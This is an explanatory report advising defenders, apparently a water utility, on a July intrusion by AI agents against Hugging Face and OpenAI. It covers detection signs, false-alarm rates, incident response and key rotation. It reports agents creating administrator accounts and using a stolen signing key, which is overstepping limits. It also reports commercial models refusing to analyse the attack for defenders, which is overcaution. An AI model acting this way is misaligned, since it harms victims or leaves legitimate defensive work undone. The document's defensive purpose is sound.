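Defenders can recognise a break-in without knowing who is responsible. Elastic, which sells security software, compared public accounts of the July intrusion with its existing detection rules and found that they covered several stages of it. It recommends watching for four signs:

- A program that serves web pages or processes files starts a command line or downloads other software.
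- A program collects passwords or keys from the machine it is running on.
- Someone uses those passwords or keys in an unusual way, for instance from a new location.
- A recently installed program, or one connected with an AI tool, contacts an unusual address, often after encoding data.

Elastic advises keeping these alarms on even for approved AI agents. An approved agent might be doing something that its owner would never approve.

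Each sign can also have an innocent cause. Suppose a company watches 100 servers for four signs, and each sign has a 5% chance per day of appearing on a given server for ordinary reasons. An alarm for every sign would produce about 20 false alarms a day. If the company responds only when at least two signs appear on the same server on the same day, it gets about 1.4 false alarms a day. If it waits for three, it gets about one every three weeks. These figures assume that the signs are independent, but a software update could easily set off several at once. Waiting for more signs also gives an intruder more time, so some signs, such as a web server collecting cloud passwords, may deserve an immediate response.

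The July agents left many signs that defenders could notice. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. According to Elastic, Hugging Face's staff also saw habits that looked unlike a careful person's, such as repeating actions that had already worked or following a clever attack with a malformed command. Elastic treats these habits as helpful context but wouldn't block anything based on them alone.

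Elastic's comparison shows that its rules match the kinds of behaviour that Hugging Face and OpenAI described, but not that the rules would have stopped the attack. The company's replay of the intrusion also used invented data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues are less optimistic and expect attacking agents to vary their methods, stay below the level of activity that triggers alarms and blend in with the legitimate agents that organisations now use. Lee says the early probing at Hugging Face fell below the threshold for action when staff looked at each probe separately.

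Hugging Face detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort security alerts and connect related ones. But much of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A small utility may gain more from paying someone to respond to alerts on weekends than from buying another set of rules.

### Preparing for the response

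Commercial models refused to analyse the July attack, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, list the passwords the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and the stolen passwords inside the company.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it does not want providers to drop their safety measures. Some providers loosen restrictions for approved security teams. Cyderes thinks this helps but doubts that a defender can count on it in the middle of the night. Few water utilities could run a large model, so most would do better to find an outside response company in advance and ask which model that company would use.

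Defenders should also be ready to rebuild systems without fully understanding what happened. Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), says Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not distinguish scattered test code from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. Lee expects agents to leave large amounts of misleading evidence unintentionally. The utility's clean copies would include the programs that run its pumps. Its staff should also practise running the pumps by hand, which would be just as useful after a flood.

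Removing an intruder's accounts may not end its access. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, but those agents had also found a signing key that let them make new administrator passes at any time. The company also has to replace such keys and delete any copies that the agents left for others to find.

A defender should also be able to contact the security teams at the main AI developers and cloud companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not connect their evidence until three days after their first contact about the intrusion. A useful contact route would therefore let a victim send stolen logins, network names and times of activity for the developer to check against its own records.

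The utility can't maintain relationships with every company that might run a stray agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange where AI developers, cloud companies and other operators would share warnings, and a standard format for reporting them. The exchange might have saved little time in July, because OpenAI matched the evidence within about a day of the alert that started its investigation. It would help more when the victim and the operator have never heard of each other, though only if the operator has noticed something to report.
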